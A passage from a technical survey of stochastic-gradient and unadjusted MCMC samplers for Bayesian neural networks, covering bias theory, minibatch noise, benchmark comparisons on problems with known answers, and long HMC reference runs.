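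Outside the Gaussian case, the inequality has been observed but not proved. Robnik and colleagues ran chains of 100 million gradient calls on standard test problems, and it held for most of them. The exception was a 32-dimensional model of Brownian motion with missing observations, where the inequality put the bias below 2% but the true bias was 3%. They could not explain this. Very unequal variances make the bias smaller than the limit, and heavier or lighter tails also reduced it in a separate test. Two other models with a similar hierarchical structure had less bias than a Gaussian.

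For a model of stock-market volatility, the usual target for $E$ was too loose and had to be lowered by a factor of 600 for one sampler and 25,000 for another. A user without a reference solution would not have known to do this. For such cases, the paper recommends rerunning the chain with half the step size.

### The gains on benchmarks and on a million dimensions

Robnik and colleagues measured how many gradient calls each sampler needed to match the accuracy of about 100 independent samples. Their baseline was the No-U-Turn sampler (NUTS), a version of HMC that chooses its path lengths automatically. They also tested Langevin dynamics with momentum and a microcanonical variant that keeps the simulated particle's speed constant, each with and without the Metropolis test.

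| Problem (dimensions) | NUTS | Langevin, adjusted | Langevin, unadjusted | Microcanonical, adjusted | Microcanonical, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian (100) | 2,391 | 803 | 563 | 436 | 246 |
| Rosenbrock "bananas" (36) | 27,070 | 19,862 | 16,820 | 18,214 | 10,688 |
| Brownian motion (32) | 5,334 | 4,667 | 2,168 | 2,876 | 1,628 |
| German credit (51) | 10,484 | 7,924 | 4,730 | 6,123 | 3,960 |
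| Item response (501) | 6,944 | 5,234 | 2,020 | 5,470 | 1,612 |
| Stochastic volatility (2,429) | 30,234 | 37,904 | 40,131 | 38,357 | 16,854 |

Dropping the test made the microcanonical sampler 1.5 to 3.4 times as efficient. The Langevin sampler gained less, and on the volatility model it did slightly worse without the test, although the adjusted version had the advantage of settings found by a grid search. On a stricter measure that includes correlations between coordinates, the unadjusted Langevin sampler also did worse on Brownian motion, where it needed 112,242 calls against the adjusted version's 93,787.

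The gains were much larger in high dimension. On a statistical physics model of a field on a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, NUTS needed 133,266 gradient calls, the adjusted microcanonical sampler 39,240 and the unadjusted one 1,344. Switching to microcanonical dynamics accounts for a factor of about 3 in the hundredfold gain over NUTS, and dropping the accept-reject test accounts for a factor of about 29. On a second field model, with two million dimensions, the counts were 127,875, 15,578 and 198, in the same order.

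These results support unadjusted sampling for problems with exact gradients and, in the largest cases, interactions only between neighbours. Robnik and colleagues did not test neural networks because they considered it controversial whether Bayesian ones have any advantage over ordinary ones.

### Total bias and bias per coordinate

Until recently, theory predicted that unadjusted samplers would also get worse with dimension. Bias is usually measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square gap that can be achieved by pairing draws from the sampler's distribution with draws from the true one. The squared gaps add across coordinates, so a million independent coordinates with a gap of 0.01 each give a distance of 10. Proofs for Langevin sampling without momentum therefore required the step size to shrink as $1/d$ or $1/\sqrt{d}$ to keep the distance fixed as the dimension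 $d$ grows.

This did not match practice, where chemists simulate up to billions of atoms with related methods and use steps of a few femtoseconds regardless of the system's size. In *Convergence of Unadjusted Langevin in High Dimensions*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2024) attribute most of the mismatch to how the bias is measured, since chemists usually want averages that involve only a few coordinates. The total bias grows with the dimension, but it is spread so evenly that any few coordinates have little of it, an effect they call delocalisation of bias.

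The proof covers posteriors with a single peak, where the curvature of the negative log posterior lies between two positive constants in every direction. The coordinates must also be independent, or the posterior Gaussian, or each coordinate must interact directly with only a few others. For independent coordinates or a Gaussian posterior, the upper bound on the bias of a single coordinate grows only as $\sqrt{\ln(2d)}$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. From 1,000 to 11.2 million coordinates, this factor rises from 2.8 to 4.1, while $\sqrt{d}$ rises about a hundredfold. With sparse interactions, the bound grows as a higher power of the logarithm. In the proof, an error passes from one coordinate to its neighbours, but the pull towards the peak shrinks it, so it fades before reaching many coordinates.

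Lacker and Zhou (2025), in *A Hierarchical Entropy Method for the Delocalization of Bias*, remove the logarithm. They also cover a second class of posteriors, in which every coordinate may interact with every other as long as the combined influence on any one is weak. Their proof requires the posterior to satisfy a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which is a weaker condition than log-concavity (the technical name for the single-peaked shape above), and parts of the posterior to satisfy a similar condition. Bounded distortions of a log-concave posterior satisfy both conditions.

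The constants in these results can be enormous. In Lacker and Zhou's theorem for sparse interactions, the upper bound on the bias grows at least as the fourth power of the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. For a posterior with variances between 0.0001 and 1, the condition number is 10,000 and its fourth power is $10^{16}$. The theorem still shows how the bias depends on dimension in this case, but its bound is too large to be useful.

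In July 2026 the group that discovered the effect extended it to samplers with momentum. In *Delocalization of Bias in Unadjusted Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Underdamped Langevin*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) prove that, up to logarithmic factors, about $\sqrt{k}$ simulation steps are enough to sample any $k$ coordinates accurately, whereas adjusted HMC needs a number that grows as $d^{1/4}$. Their weak-interaction condition is strict. For HMC, the combined influence of all other coordinates on any one must be less than a fiftieth of the smallest curvature. They leave posteriors that are not log-concave to future work.

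### Whether a network's prediction qualifies

A prediction depends on all the weights, so results about a few coordinates do not directly apply to it. A counterexample in the 2024 paper shows how small biases can add up. It has $d$ independent coordinates, each with variance 1 and a slightly lopsided distribution, and the sampler shifts each mean by $\delta$. The sum of the coordinates divided by $\sqrt{d}$ also has variance 1, but its mean shifts by $\delta\sqrt{d}$. With $\delta = 0.001$ and 11.2 million coordinates, the shift is 3.3 standard deviations. Rotating the axes can make this scaled sum a coordinate, so even a single coordinate can have a large bias.

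A prediction that responds a little to every weight resembles such a sum. Its bias is large if the shifts of the weights mostly push the prediction the same way, and small if they cancel. Yifan Chen and colleagues give a formula that helps to tell which. For a quantity $f$ and SGLD with exact gradients and a small step size $\epsilon$, the bias is approximately

$$\frac{\epsilon}{8}\Big(\mathbb{E}[\nabla^2 f] + \operatorname{Cov}\big(f,\; \nabla^2 \ln p(\theta \mid D)\big)\Big),$$

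where $\nabla^2$ adds up the second derivatives with respect to all the weights, and the average and covariance are over the true posterior. The first term is zero if the prediction is linear in the weights. The second is zero if the posterior is Gaussian, because its curvature is then the same everywhere. Otherwise it is large when the prediction tends to be higher where the posterior is more sharply curved. In a network both terms are sums over millions of weights, and no theorem limits them.

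In the most favourable case, the network's outputs are nearly linear in the weights across a nearly Gaussian posterior. The mean prediction is then almost unbiased, and the variance is too large by at most the factor for the narrowest direction, whatever the dimension. In linear regression with a flat prior, averaged over the training inputs, every direction contributes equally to the prediction's variance, because the predictions are most sensitive to the directions that the data constrain most. The average excess is therefore at most $b$, the quantity that the energy error limits. Predictions for unfamiliar inputs depend more on the wide directions, where discretisation bias is smallest but exploration takes longest.

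Paulin and colleagues measured the bias of predictions in a logistic regression on images of clothing, which has a single-peaked posterior. For 10,000 test images, they compared the probability of the correct class between linked chains with step sizes $h$ and $h/2$. The bias appeared to depend less on dimension than the $\sqrt{d}$ in their theorem, and they consider this consistent with delocalisation. Their example suggests that predictions can benefit from delocalisation even when they depend on all the weights, though the model is much simpler than a network with hidden layers.

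### What minibatches change

The results so far assume exact gradients, except for those of Paulin and colleagues. With fresh random minibatches, accurate momentum samplers are first-order (bias proportional to $h$) instead of second-order (proportional to $h^2$). Paulin and colleagues credit this result to Vollmer and colleagues (2016), among others. With first-order bias, the sum to minimise in the calculation behind the one-fifth rule becomes $Ah^2 + B/h$, and at the best step size the squared bias is a third of the squared error.

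| Sampler | Bias proportional to | Best share of squared bias | Steps needed for a tenth of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Metropolis test | none | 0 | 100 times as many |
| Momentum, exact gradients | $h^2$ | one fifth | 316 times |
| Momentum, fresh random minibatches | $h$ | one third | 1,000 times |
| Momentum, minibatches in forward and reverse order | $h^2$ | one fifth | 316 times |

A sampler's order describes how quickly its bias shrinks as the step size decreases, but the bias may still be very large at the step sizes people use. Brosse and colleagues' 2018 proof that SGLD comes to resemble plain stochastic gradient descent illustrates this problem. In the earlier example of estimating a mean from 100,000 measurements, SGLD's variance was 26.7 times the correct value. Halving the step size cuts the ratio to 13.7, as expected for a first-order sampler, but reducing the excess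 to 10% would require steps about 250 times smaller than the original.

Paulin and colleagues prove that the total bias of their forward-and-reverse scheme is at most a constant times $h^2\sqrt{d}$ if the loss on every minibatch is strongly convex, which means it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. The errors cancel only over a complete sweep through the data and back, so the constant depends on the number of minibatches. The simplest form of the theorem requires one pass through the data to take less than a twelfth of the damping time, which is the simulated time in which friction damps the momentum. The constant then grows as the number of minibatches to the power 5/2, which is a factor of 5.6 million for 500 minibatches. For longer steps, up to half the damping time each, a bound proportional to $h^2\sqrt{d}$ still holds, with a more complicated constant. A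 second theorem gives a tighter bound when the steps are long and there are many minibatches, although part of it shrinks only as $\sqrt{h}$.

The simplest experiment by Paulin and colleagues suggests a less demanding way to achieve second-order bias. On a one-dimensional Gaussian split into two minibatches, two accurate samplers had second-order bias when they used every minibatch once before repeating any, as ordinary training does, but first-order bias when they drew minibatches independently. The paper does not prove that this holds in general.

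Another approach is to run the Metropolis test on only part of the data. Bieringer, Kasieczka and colleagues (2026), in *The surrogate Gibbs-posterior of a corrected stochastic MALA*, study a test of this kind for Langevin sampling. Without a correction, the chain settles on a surrogate posterior that corresponds to a smaller dataset. In the example of estimating a mean, a posterior based on a tenth of the data would be about three times too wide. They add a simple correction term and prove that the distance between the surrogate and the original posterior then shrinks as the full dataset grows. They also prove that, for deep networks, the surrogate concentrates around the true function at the best possible rate. For shallow networks, they analyse how large its credible regions are and how often they contain the truth. The theorems don't cover how long a chain takes to explore the surrogate.

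Whether minibatches save computation depends on the accuracy required. Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, count the single-example gradients that SGLD and its full-gradient counterpart need to estimate an average with error $a$. They assume that the gradient for each example alone would draw the weights towards a single centre. Ignoring constants, full gradients take less computation only if the dataset has fewer than $1/a$ examples (100 for an error of 0.01) and each minibatch leaves out enough of them.

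The saving is much smaller, however, if one wants the posterior's width as well as its location. With 50,000 examples and noise of variance 1, the posterior of a mean has a standard deviation of about 0.0045. By Majka and colleagues' formulas, SGLD with minibatches of 100 can locate the mean to within 0.01 with about 1/500 of the computation that full gradients need. But this error is larger than the posterior's standard deviation. If the error must be a tenth of the standard deviation, SGLD needs about 1/22 as much computation as full gradients.

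In that second case, the total computation hardly depends on the minibatch size up to about 2,200 examples, because smaller minibatches require proportionally smaller steps. Above that size, larger minibatches only add computation. Majka and colleagues thus correct an earlier analysis, which had concluded that the total computation never depends on minibatch size. Their theorems cover quantities that change at a limited rate as the weights change. This excludes the square of a weight, which is needed to calculate a variance, so the comparison could come out differently for the spread.

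### Why no theorem covers a real network

Most of these theorems require a log-concave posterior, which a network with a hidden layer cannot have except in a trivial case. Swapping two hidden neurons, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's function or, with the usual priors, the posterior probability. A strongly log-concave posterior has exactly one peak, so no swap could move it. All the hidden neurons would then be identical at the peak, making the layer equivalent to a single neuron there.

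The weaker conditions of Lacker and Zhou allow some departure from this shape, but they still require a Lipschitz gradient, meaning one that changes at most in proportion to the change in the weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, show that this condition fails even for deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices in turn without any activation function. They prove that the squared-error loss of such a network with $L$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2L$ in the weights. With two layers the degree is already four, so the gradient can grow as the cube of the weights.

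Instead of the Lipschitz condition, the SGLD guarantees by Teh and colleagues (2016) and Vollmer and colleagues require a helper function that is at least as large as the squared gradient, up to a constant, and has bounded second derivatives. Such a function can grow at most quadratically, so the gradient can grow at most linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland's lemma rules out this linear bound as well.

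SGLD can diverge even on a network with two weights. Let the output be $w_1 w_2 x$, with a single training example that has input 1 and target 0. With noise of variance 1, the negative log-likelihood is $w_1^2 w_2^2/2$ plus a constant, and its slope with respect to $w_1$ is $w_1 w_2^2$. If both weights are 10 and the step size is 0.1, SGLD without its noise moves them to $10 - 0.05 \times 1{,}000 = -40$, and the next step takes them to 3,160. At this step size, the noiseless updates diverge whenever the two weights start equal and larger than about 6.3. A Metropolis test would almost certainly reject the first move from 10 to −40.

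Hitchcock and Hoogland cite a 2011 theorem that unadjusted Langevin sampling diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly. This may still happen so rarely that no user ever sees it, because small steps push the region where the chain diverges far out to where the posterior has almost no probability, and a chain that starts at a trained network may never get there. The theorem rules out a guarantee for infinitely long runs, but it does not show that a run of ordinary length goes wrong.

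Confining the weights can repair the growth condition. Paulin and colleagues do this when they sample networks, by keeping the chain in a box around a trained solution and adding a penalty for moving away from it. In their experiments the penalty raises the curvature by 50 in every direction, which makes the target strongly convex if the original loss nowhere curves downwards by as much as that. Their theorem would then apply to the new target, which is not the network's posterior.

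Restricting the weights to a box would limit the growth of the gradient, but the posterior would still have separate peaks. General inequalities for distributions with several peaks have constants that grow exponentially with the height of the barriers between the peaks. With 50,000 training examples, if the average loss rises by only 0.1 nats along a path between two solutions, the barrier on that path is 5,000 nats. The resulting factor of $e^{5000}$ makes any bound on the bias derived this way too large to be useful.

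Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore propose testing only whether a sampler represents the region around one solution correctly. Even there, the usual Gaussian approximation fails, because many combinations of weights give exactly the same function and the loss is flat along them. In deep linear networks with up to about 100 million weights, they find that some stochastic gradient samplers recover a known property of this local geometry, though no existing theorem explains why.

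## Tests on problems whose exact answer is known

Where the theorems don't apply, researchers can still measure a sampler's error directly. They choose a distribution whose averages can be computed exactly, run the sampler on it for a fixed amount of computation, and compare its estimates with the exact values. The difference includes exploration error and random error as well as asymptotic bias, so it measures the total error a user would get for that much computation. How well it predicts the error on a trained network depends on how closely the test problem resembles one.

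### Injected noise in ten dimensions

Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, built three ten-dimensional problems with known answers. The first is a Gaussian with variances from 0.01 to 100 along randomly oriented axes. The second, the Rosenbrock distribution, consists of five pairs of coordinates, each with a banana-shaped distribution. The third is a funnel, in which one coordinate sets the spread of the other nine. These problems have no training data, so they imitated minibatches by adding random noise to the exact gradients.

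For each coordinate they compared the average of its square with the true value:

$$b^2 = \frac{\left(\text{sampled mean of } \theta^2 - \text{true mean of } \theta^2\right)^2}{\text{true variance of } \theta^2}.$$

With $n$ independent exact draws, the expected value of $b^2$ is $1/n$, so 0.01 is the value expected from 100 draws and 0.5 the value expected from two. For a Gaussian coordinate centred at zero, $b^2 = 0.5$ means the variance is wrong by 100%.

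The team ran SGLD, SGHMC (the momentum sampler with friction by Tianqi Chen and colleagues), and two microcanonical samplers, which keep the simulated particle's speed constant. The microcanonical samplers add no noise of their own and rely on the gradient noise to change the particle's direction. Each result is an average over ten chains of a million steps.

| Target | Gradient noise | SGLD | SGHMC | Microcanonical | Microcanonical, preconditioned |
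|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Equal | 0.033 | 0.095 | 0.003 | 0.006 |
| | Unequal | 0.184 | 0.186 | 0.245 | 0.038 |
| | Unequal, rotated | 0.189 | 0.235 | 0.502 | 0.055 |
| | Unequal, varying with position | 0.328 | 0.331 | 0.157 | 0.093 |
| Rosenbrock | Equal | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| | Unequal | 0.085 | 0.160 | 0.302 | 0.046 |
| | Unequal, rotated | 0.074 | 0.085 | 0.265 | 0.070 |
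| | Unequal, varying with position | 0.079 | 0.095 | 0.048 | 0.052 |
| Funnel | Equal | 0.141 | 0.128 | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| | Unequal | 0.063 | 0.077 | 0.283 | 0.042 |
| | Unequal, rotated | 0.147 | 0.138 | 0.453 | 0.004 |
| | Unequal, varying with position | 0.241 | 0.218 | 0.023 | 0.012 |

The Gaussian and Rosenbrock rows average $b^2$ over the ten coordinates, while the funnel rows give $b^2$ for the worst coordinate. Equal noise has variance 256 in every direction. Unequal noise has variances from 2.56 to 25,600, and their average is about 16 times as large, so the two kinds of noise differ in strength as well as shape.

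The plain microcanonical sampler had the lowest error on all three targets when the noise was equal, but the highest when the noise was unequal and did not vary with position.

### Why unequal noise does the damage

A microcanonical particle changes direction only when something pushes it sideways. Noise that is equally strong in all directions turns the particle equally fast whichever way it is heading, so no heading becomes more likely than another. Sommer and colleagues prove that, with such noise of any strength, the sampler converges to the correct distribution in the limit of small steps.

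Now suppose there are two weights, and the noise variance is four times as large along the first axis as along the second. The noise pushes a particle sideways more strongly when it is moving along the second axis, so it turns away from that axis sooner. On a flat stretch of the posterior, the particle ends up four times as likely to be heading along the first axis as along the second. It therefore moves too much along the first axis, as if the temperature were higher in that direction.

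SGLD has a different problem. For a Gaussian posterior, gradient noise of variance $V$ multiplies the sampled variance by $1 + \epsilon V/4$. Keeping the excess below 10% requires a step size $\epsilon$ of at most 0.0016 when $V$ is 256, but 0.000016 when $V$ is 25,600. The noisiest direction therefore limits the step size for all the others, and the chain moves slowly along the wide directions.

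Preconditioning rescales each weight by its own gradient noise, so that the noise is equally strong for every weight. The sampler estimates the noise from running averages over roughly the last hundred steps. Preconditioning cut the error on the rotated Gaussian problem from 0.502 to 0.055. Some bias remains because rescaling the weights individually cannot remove correlations between their noise, and because the sampler omits the correction term that a position-dependent rescaling needs. The largest remaining error, 0.093, is what 11 independent draws would give. A microcanonical sampler with exact gradients reached 0.0001 on the same target, equivalent to 10,000 independent draws.

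The team also tried noise with heavier tails than a Gaussian. They describe the increase in error as mild at worst, which fits most of their results. But on the funnel with position-dependent noise, the preconditioned sampler's error rose sevenfold, from 0.012 to 0.084.

There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. The team chose each step size by searching for the one that gave the smallest error, which requires knowing the true answer. The samplers in the table also differ slightly from those used on large networks. On an image classifier with 428,000 weights, both microcanonical samplers diverged at every step size the team tried, while an adaptive version of SGHMC remained stable. The team fixed the divergence by rejecting steps with unusually large energy errors and adjusting the step size during the run. They left this fix out of the ten-dimensional tests because such errors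 almost never occurred there, and its effect on the bias has not been measured.

### The volume of near-optimal weights

It is hard to find a problem with millions of weights and a known answer. Hitchcock and Hoogland use deep linear networks, for which mathematicians have worked out one property of the posterior around a solution. This property, the local learning coefficient, describes how fast the volume of near-optimal weights grows as one tolerates a higher loss. If $V(a)$ is the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $a$ of the minimum, then for small $a$

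$$V(a) \approx c\, a^{\lambda},$$

apart from a possible logarithmic factor, and $\lambda$ is the coefficient.

For a bowl with two weights and loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the near-optimal settings form a disc of area $\pi a$, so $\lambda$ is 1. In general, a bowl's coefficient is half its number of weights. The two-weight network with output $w_1 w_2 x$ and target 0 has loss $w_1^2 w_2^2$, which is zero along both axes, so its near-optimal settings form a cross. Tightening the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the disc's area a hundredfold, but the cross's area within the square from −1 to 1 shrinks only from 1.32 to 0.22. The cross has a coefficient of 1/2. Mathematicians call such a flat minimum degenerate, and a lower coefficient means more degeneracy.

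A sampler can estimate the coefficient from the average loss $\bar{L}$ along its chain:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\bar{L} - L(w_0)\right),$$

where $w_0$ is the solution at which the chain starts, $n$ is the number of training examples and $\beta$ is one divided by the temperature. In a bowl, each direction adds one half to this estimate. If the chain spreads too widely, the estimate is too high, and if it has not yet spread far enough, the estimate is too low.

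Deep linear networks are useful here because Miki Aoyagi published a formula in 2024 for their lowest coefficient. For a network with two layers of 100 by 100 weights that has to learn to output zero, the formula gives 3,750. A bowl-shaped minimum with the same 20,000 weights would have a coefficient of 10,000, so assuming a Gaussian posterior would overestimate the coefficient by a factor of more than two. For other, less degenerate solutions, Hitchcock and Hoogland calculate the coefficient by solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which is feasible only up to about 10,000 weights.

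The set-up differs from sampling an actual posterior in two ways. It sets $\beta$ to $1/\ln n$, following the theory behind the estimate, which for a million examples means a temperature of 13.8. It also uses a Gaussian prior centred on the starting point, which keeps the chain near that point.

### Five samplers on deep linear networks

Hitchcock and Hoogland tested SGLD, SGHMC, SGNHT (a variant of SGHMC that adjusts its own friction), and two samplers that adapt the step size of each weight. These two are preconditioned SGLD, which borrows from the training method RMSProp, and AdamSGLD, which adds a running average of the gradients. Each chain took 50,000 steps with minibatches of 500, and the estimate used only the last 5,000 steps. The largest networks had about 100 million weights.

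The adaptive samplers were the most reliable at the most degenerate solutions of networks with 1 million weights or more. They gave accurate estimates over a wider range of step sizes, and their estimates varied less from network to network. Their advantage was smaller at 100 million weights than at 10 million, and less clear at 100,000. With SGLD, many runs broke down numerically at the step sizes where the average error was near zero.

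The small networks, where the team could also test less degenerate solutions, gave a different ranking:

| Sampler | Less degenerate solutions | Most degenerate solutions |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | Accurate | Too low, with more scatter |
| SGHMC and SGNHT | Accurate | Similar accuracy, with more scatter |
| RMSProp SGLD and AdamSGLD | Consistently too high | Slightly too high at most, with more scatter |

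SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall at this size. Nobody knows whether they would also do best at less degenerate solutions of large networks, because the true values are too hard to compute there. Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimates.

Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but this is only limited evidence that the samplers are accurate. If the steps are small, the chain has not spread far enough after 50,000 steps, and the estimate is too low. Discretisation and gradient noise push the estimate up when the steps are large. The two errors can cancel at an intermediate step size, as they did in the earlier example of a chain stopped after ten steps. Accuracy across a wide range of step sizes is better evidence, since errors that cancel by chance should stop cancelling when the step size changes.

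When the step size is too large, RMSProp SGLD produces spikes in the loss and estimates far above half the number of weights, the largest value the coefficient can take. AdamSGLD gets worse gradually, without obvious signs in its loss.

To see whether this carries over to a network people might use, the team trained a small language model with four layers and estimated the coefficient of one of its attention heads (components that pass information between words) at different stages of training. RMSProp SGLD gave similar curves at different step sizes and returned an error value instead of a number when the step was too large. Plain SGLD returned plausible numbers that depended on the step size. There is no true value to compare against for this model, so the test shows that most of plain SGLD's estimates must be wrong, but not that RMSProp SGLD's are right.

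### How a biased sampler can come out best

RMSProp SGLD did well in this benchmark although it omits the correction term for adaptive step sizes. Rensmeyer and Niggemann have shown on a one-dimensional problem how large the resulting bias can be. They ran four adaptive samplers on a standard normal distribution, which has variance 1, with exact gradients and ten million steps of size 0.0001. The histograms matched the densities they had derived, which have a variance of 1.9 for preconditioned SGLD, 2.0 for the newer Monge and Shampoo versions, and 0.47 for Adam SGLD.

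The Adam SGLD in this test is a different algorithm from the one in the benchmark. It adapts only an extra push towards higher probability, which makes the sampled distribution too narrow. The benchmark version also adapts the injected noise, so with very small steps it should behave like preconditioned SGLD and spread too widely. That would fit its overestimates on the small networks, though nobody has tested this explanation.

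Minibatch noise is probably one reason the bias does less harm in the benchmark. In the one-dimensional test the gradient was exact, so the sampler's step size depended entirely on its position and became very large near the peak. With gradient noise of variance 25, the running average of squared gradients is about $\theta^2 + 25$, and the factor that multiplies the step is 0.200 at the centre and 0.186 two standard deviations away. Because this factor hardly changes, the missing correction term inflates the variance by only about 4%, instead of nearly doubling it. The gradient noise also causes a bias of its own. In the benchmark, minibatches contain 500 of a million examples and the chain stays close to a solution, where the true gradient is small, so noise probably dominates the gradient there too.

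Rensmeyer and Niggemann discuss a method by Wenzel and colleagues (2020) that deliberately produces a similar effect. It uses one step size per layer and updates it only every few thousand steps, so the step size stays nearly constant along the chain. The drawback is that the sampler no longer adapts to its immediate surroundings.

Speed is the other likely reason. Plain SGLD needs steps small enough for the most sharply curved direction, so after 50,000 steps it may have covered little of the flatter ones. On the small networks, its estimates were too low at the most degenerate solutions, and larger steps mainly caused more numerical failures. An adaptive sampler explores the flat directions faster, which can outweigh its bias. With many more steps, the ranking could reverse.

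### Whether newer methods remove the trade-off

SA-SGLD, the 2025 method by Rajpal and colleagues, avoids the correction term by adapting one step size for the whole network. They tested it on two distributions in two dimensions. One of them, the "star", has the negative log density

$$U(x, y) = x^2 + 1000\,x^2 y^2 + y^2,$$

which gives it four narrow arms along the axes. At the centre, the curvature in the $y$ direction is 2. One unit along the $x$ arm it is 2,002, so a fixed step has to be about a thousand times smaller there to remain stable. SGLD rarely got far into the arms, while SA-SGLD shortened its steps and entered them.

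The exact averages of a two-dimensional distribution are easy to compute numerically, but the paper evaluates both tests by plots, so it does not show how much bias remains. Its theorem shows only that the bias is at most proportional to the step size, as for SGLD. The theorem also assumes a Lipschitz gradient, which the star does not have, and the paper lists other assumptions that it does not prove. On a network that classifies handwritten digits, SA-SGLD improved the negative log-likelihood from 0.086 to 0.080 with a prior that favours sparse weights, but made no difference with a Gaussian prior.

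Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, tackle gradient noise instead. In their lattice random walk, every weight moves up or down by exactly $\sqrt{2\delta}$ at each step, where $\delta$ is the step size (half the $\epsilon$ of SGLD). The gradient only changes the odds. The probability of moving up is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{2}}\; g,$$

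where $g$ is the minibatch estimate of the slope of the negative log posterior. With $\delta = 0.0001$ and $g = 20$, a weight moves by 0.014, down with probability 57% and up with probability 43%.

A noisy gradient cannot make such a step larger. For one weight with a Gaussian posterior of variance $s$, each squared step adds $2\delta$ to the samples' current variance $v$, and the average pull toward the mean removes $2\delta v/s$. These balance at $v = s$, so the variance is exactly right regardless of the gradient noise. In several dimensions, the noise still has an effect through correlations between weights.

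When $g$ is so large that the formula would give a probability outside the range from 0 to 1, the method cuts the probability off at 0 or 1. In the earlier example with $V = 25$, where SGLD settled at a variance of 1.67 instead of 1, the limit on $g$ is 6.3. The noise has a standard deviation of 5 and exceeds this limit about a fifth of the time. The cut-off weakens the pull towards the centre, and the variance comes out at roughly 1.3, which is closer to 1 than SGLD's but still too high.

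Mensch and colleagues tested the method on a linear regression with 20 weights, whose posterior is exactly Gaussian. They ran 2,000 chains of 10,000 steps with slowly shrinking step sizes, then compared the samples with the posterior using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Even 2,000 exact draws from the posterior would give a divergence of about 0.055.

| Minibatch (of 1,000 examples) | Initial step size | SGLD | Lattice random walk |
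|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.001 | 19.9 | 6.1 |
| 8 | 0.0001 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 0.001 | 2.44 | 0.73 |
| 32 | 0.0001 | 0.087 | 0.064 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.315 | 0.074 |
| 128 | 0.0001 | 0.054 | 0.054 |

The lattice walk was much more accurate than SGLD with small minibatches or large steps, but no better once SGLD had reached the error floor. The team also compared the two on a logistic regression with 31 weights, using a long run of NUTS as the reference. They report that the lattice walk was consistently more accurate, but their numbers are more mixed. At the middle of three step sizes, SGLD was more accurate for every minibatch size of 8 or more. With minibatches of 32, for example, its error was 0.25 against 0.45 for the lattice walk. For minibatches of 16 or more, SGLD at its best step size was also more accurate than the lattice walk at its best. The lattice walk is therefore the safer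 choice for a user who cannot tune the step size, though a well-tuned SGLD can be closer to the posterior.

Bounded steps also prevent the explosions that can occur with SGLD on deep networks. In the two-weight example where SGLD jumped from 10 to −40 and then to 3,160, each weight would move by only 0.32 per step. But the walk uses the same step size for every weight, so it moves slowly when some directions are much narrower than others. Neither new method removes the conflict between adapting to each weight and keeping the correct target with little computation, and neither paper includes a test on a deep network with a known answer.

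### Linear networks and nearby solutions

Deep linear networks have no activation functions, so they have only some of the flat directions of real networks. For example, in a network whose neurons output zero for negative inputs, the outgoing weights of a neuron that is never active on the training data can take any value without changing the loss. An input from a new hospital might activate the neuron, and those weights would then affect the prediction. Deep linear networks have no such neurons. Hitchcock and Hoogland add that the learning coefficient of a deep linear network is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of solutions. In other networks it can be lower, so their minima may be flatter than any in the benchmark.

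The coefficient also reduces the chain to one number, the average training loss. Two samplers with the same average loss could still differ in which directions they show as uncertain, and therefore in the epistemic uncertainty they give for a new prediction.

The benchmark's main limitation is that it starts each chain at a perfect solution and holds it there, so it cannot show whether a sampler would find other solutions or visit them in the right proportions. Among the problems with known answers, the closest test of this is a mixture of 25 Gaussian peaks on a square grid, on which Sommer and colleagues ran their preconditioned sampler with equal noise. A single chain crossed between peaks, and ten chains together found them all. But the peaks are 2 apart and each has a standard deviation of 0.55, so the density halfway between neighbours is still 38% of its maximum. The barrier is therefore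 only about 1 nat, compared with 5,000 nats in the earlier example of a network trained on 50,000 images.

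## Comparisons with long runs of an exact sampler

Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a trained image classifier, but a long run of HMC can approximate it. HMC with the Metropolis test has no asymptotic bias, so researchers can compare the predictions of a sampler that needs less computation with those of the HMC run, one by one. Unlike most tests with known answers, this comparison shows what happens when a sampler misses whole regions of weight space, provided the HMC run found them.

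### The 2021 reference run

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) produced the best-known reference of this kind in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* Their main network was a ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 270,000 weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and computed every gradient on the full set. They used 512 of Google's TPU chips. They ran three chains, discarding the first 50 networks from each and keeping the next 240, for a reference of 720 networks.

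The HMC computation took more than 60 million epochs (passes through the training data), or about 70,000 for each network. HMC needs so many because it takes many tiny steps to produce each network, and every step uses a gradient computed on the full training set. An earlier draft of *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* reports that each network took roughly one hour. It also lists 50,000 epochs for SGLD and 25,000 for a deep ensemble of 50 networks, about a thousandth of HMC's total or less.

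Unlike ordinary image training, the set-up leaves out data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images and so changes the target. It also replaces batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the other images in its minibatch.

### Agreement and total variation

For each test image, a method gives a list of ten probabilities, one per class. Izmailov and colleagues compared these lists with those from HMC in two ways. Agreement is the share of test images for which both lists have the same class at the top. Total variation measures how far apart the probabilities are:

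$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\sum_{c=1}^{10}\left|r_{kc} - q_{kc}\right|,$$

where $r_{kc}$ is the probability that HMC gives to class $c$ for test image $k$, $q_{kc}$ is the other method's probability, and $n$ is the number of test images. It is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with nothing in common.

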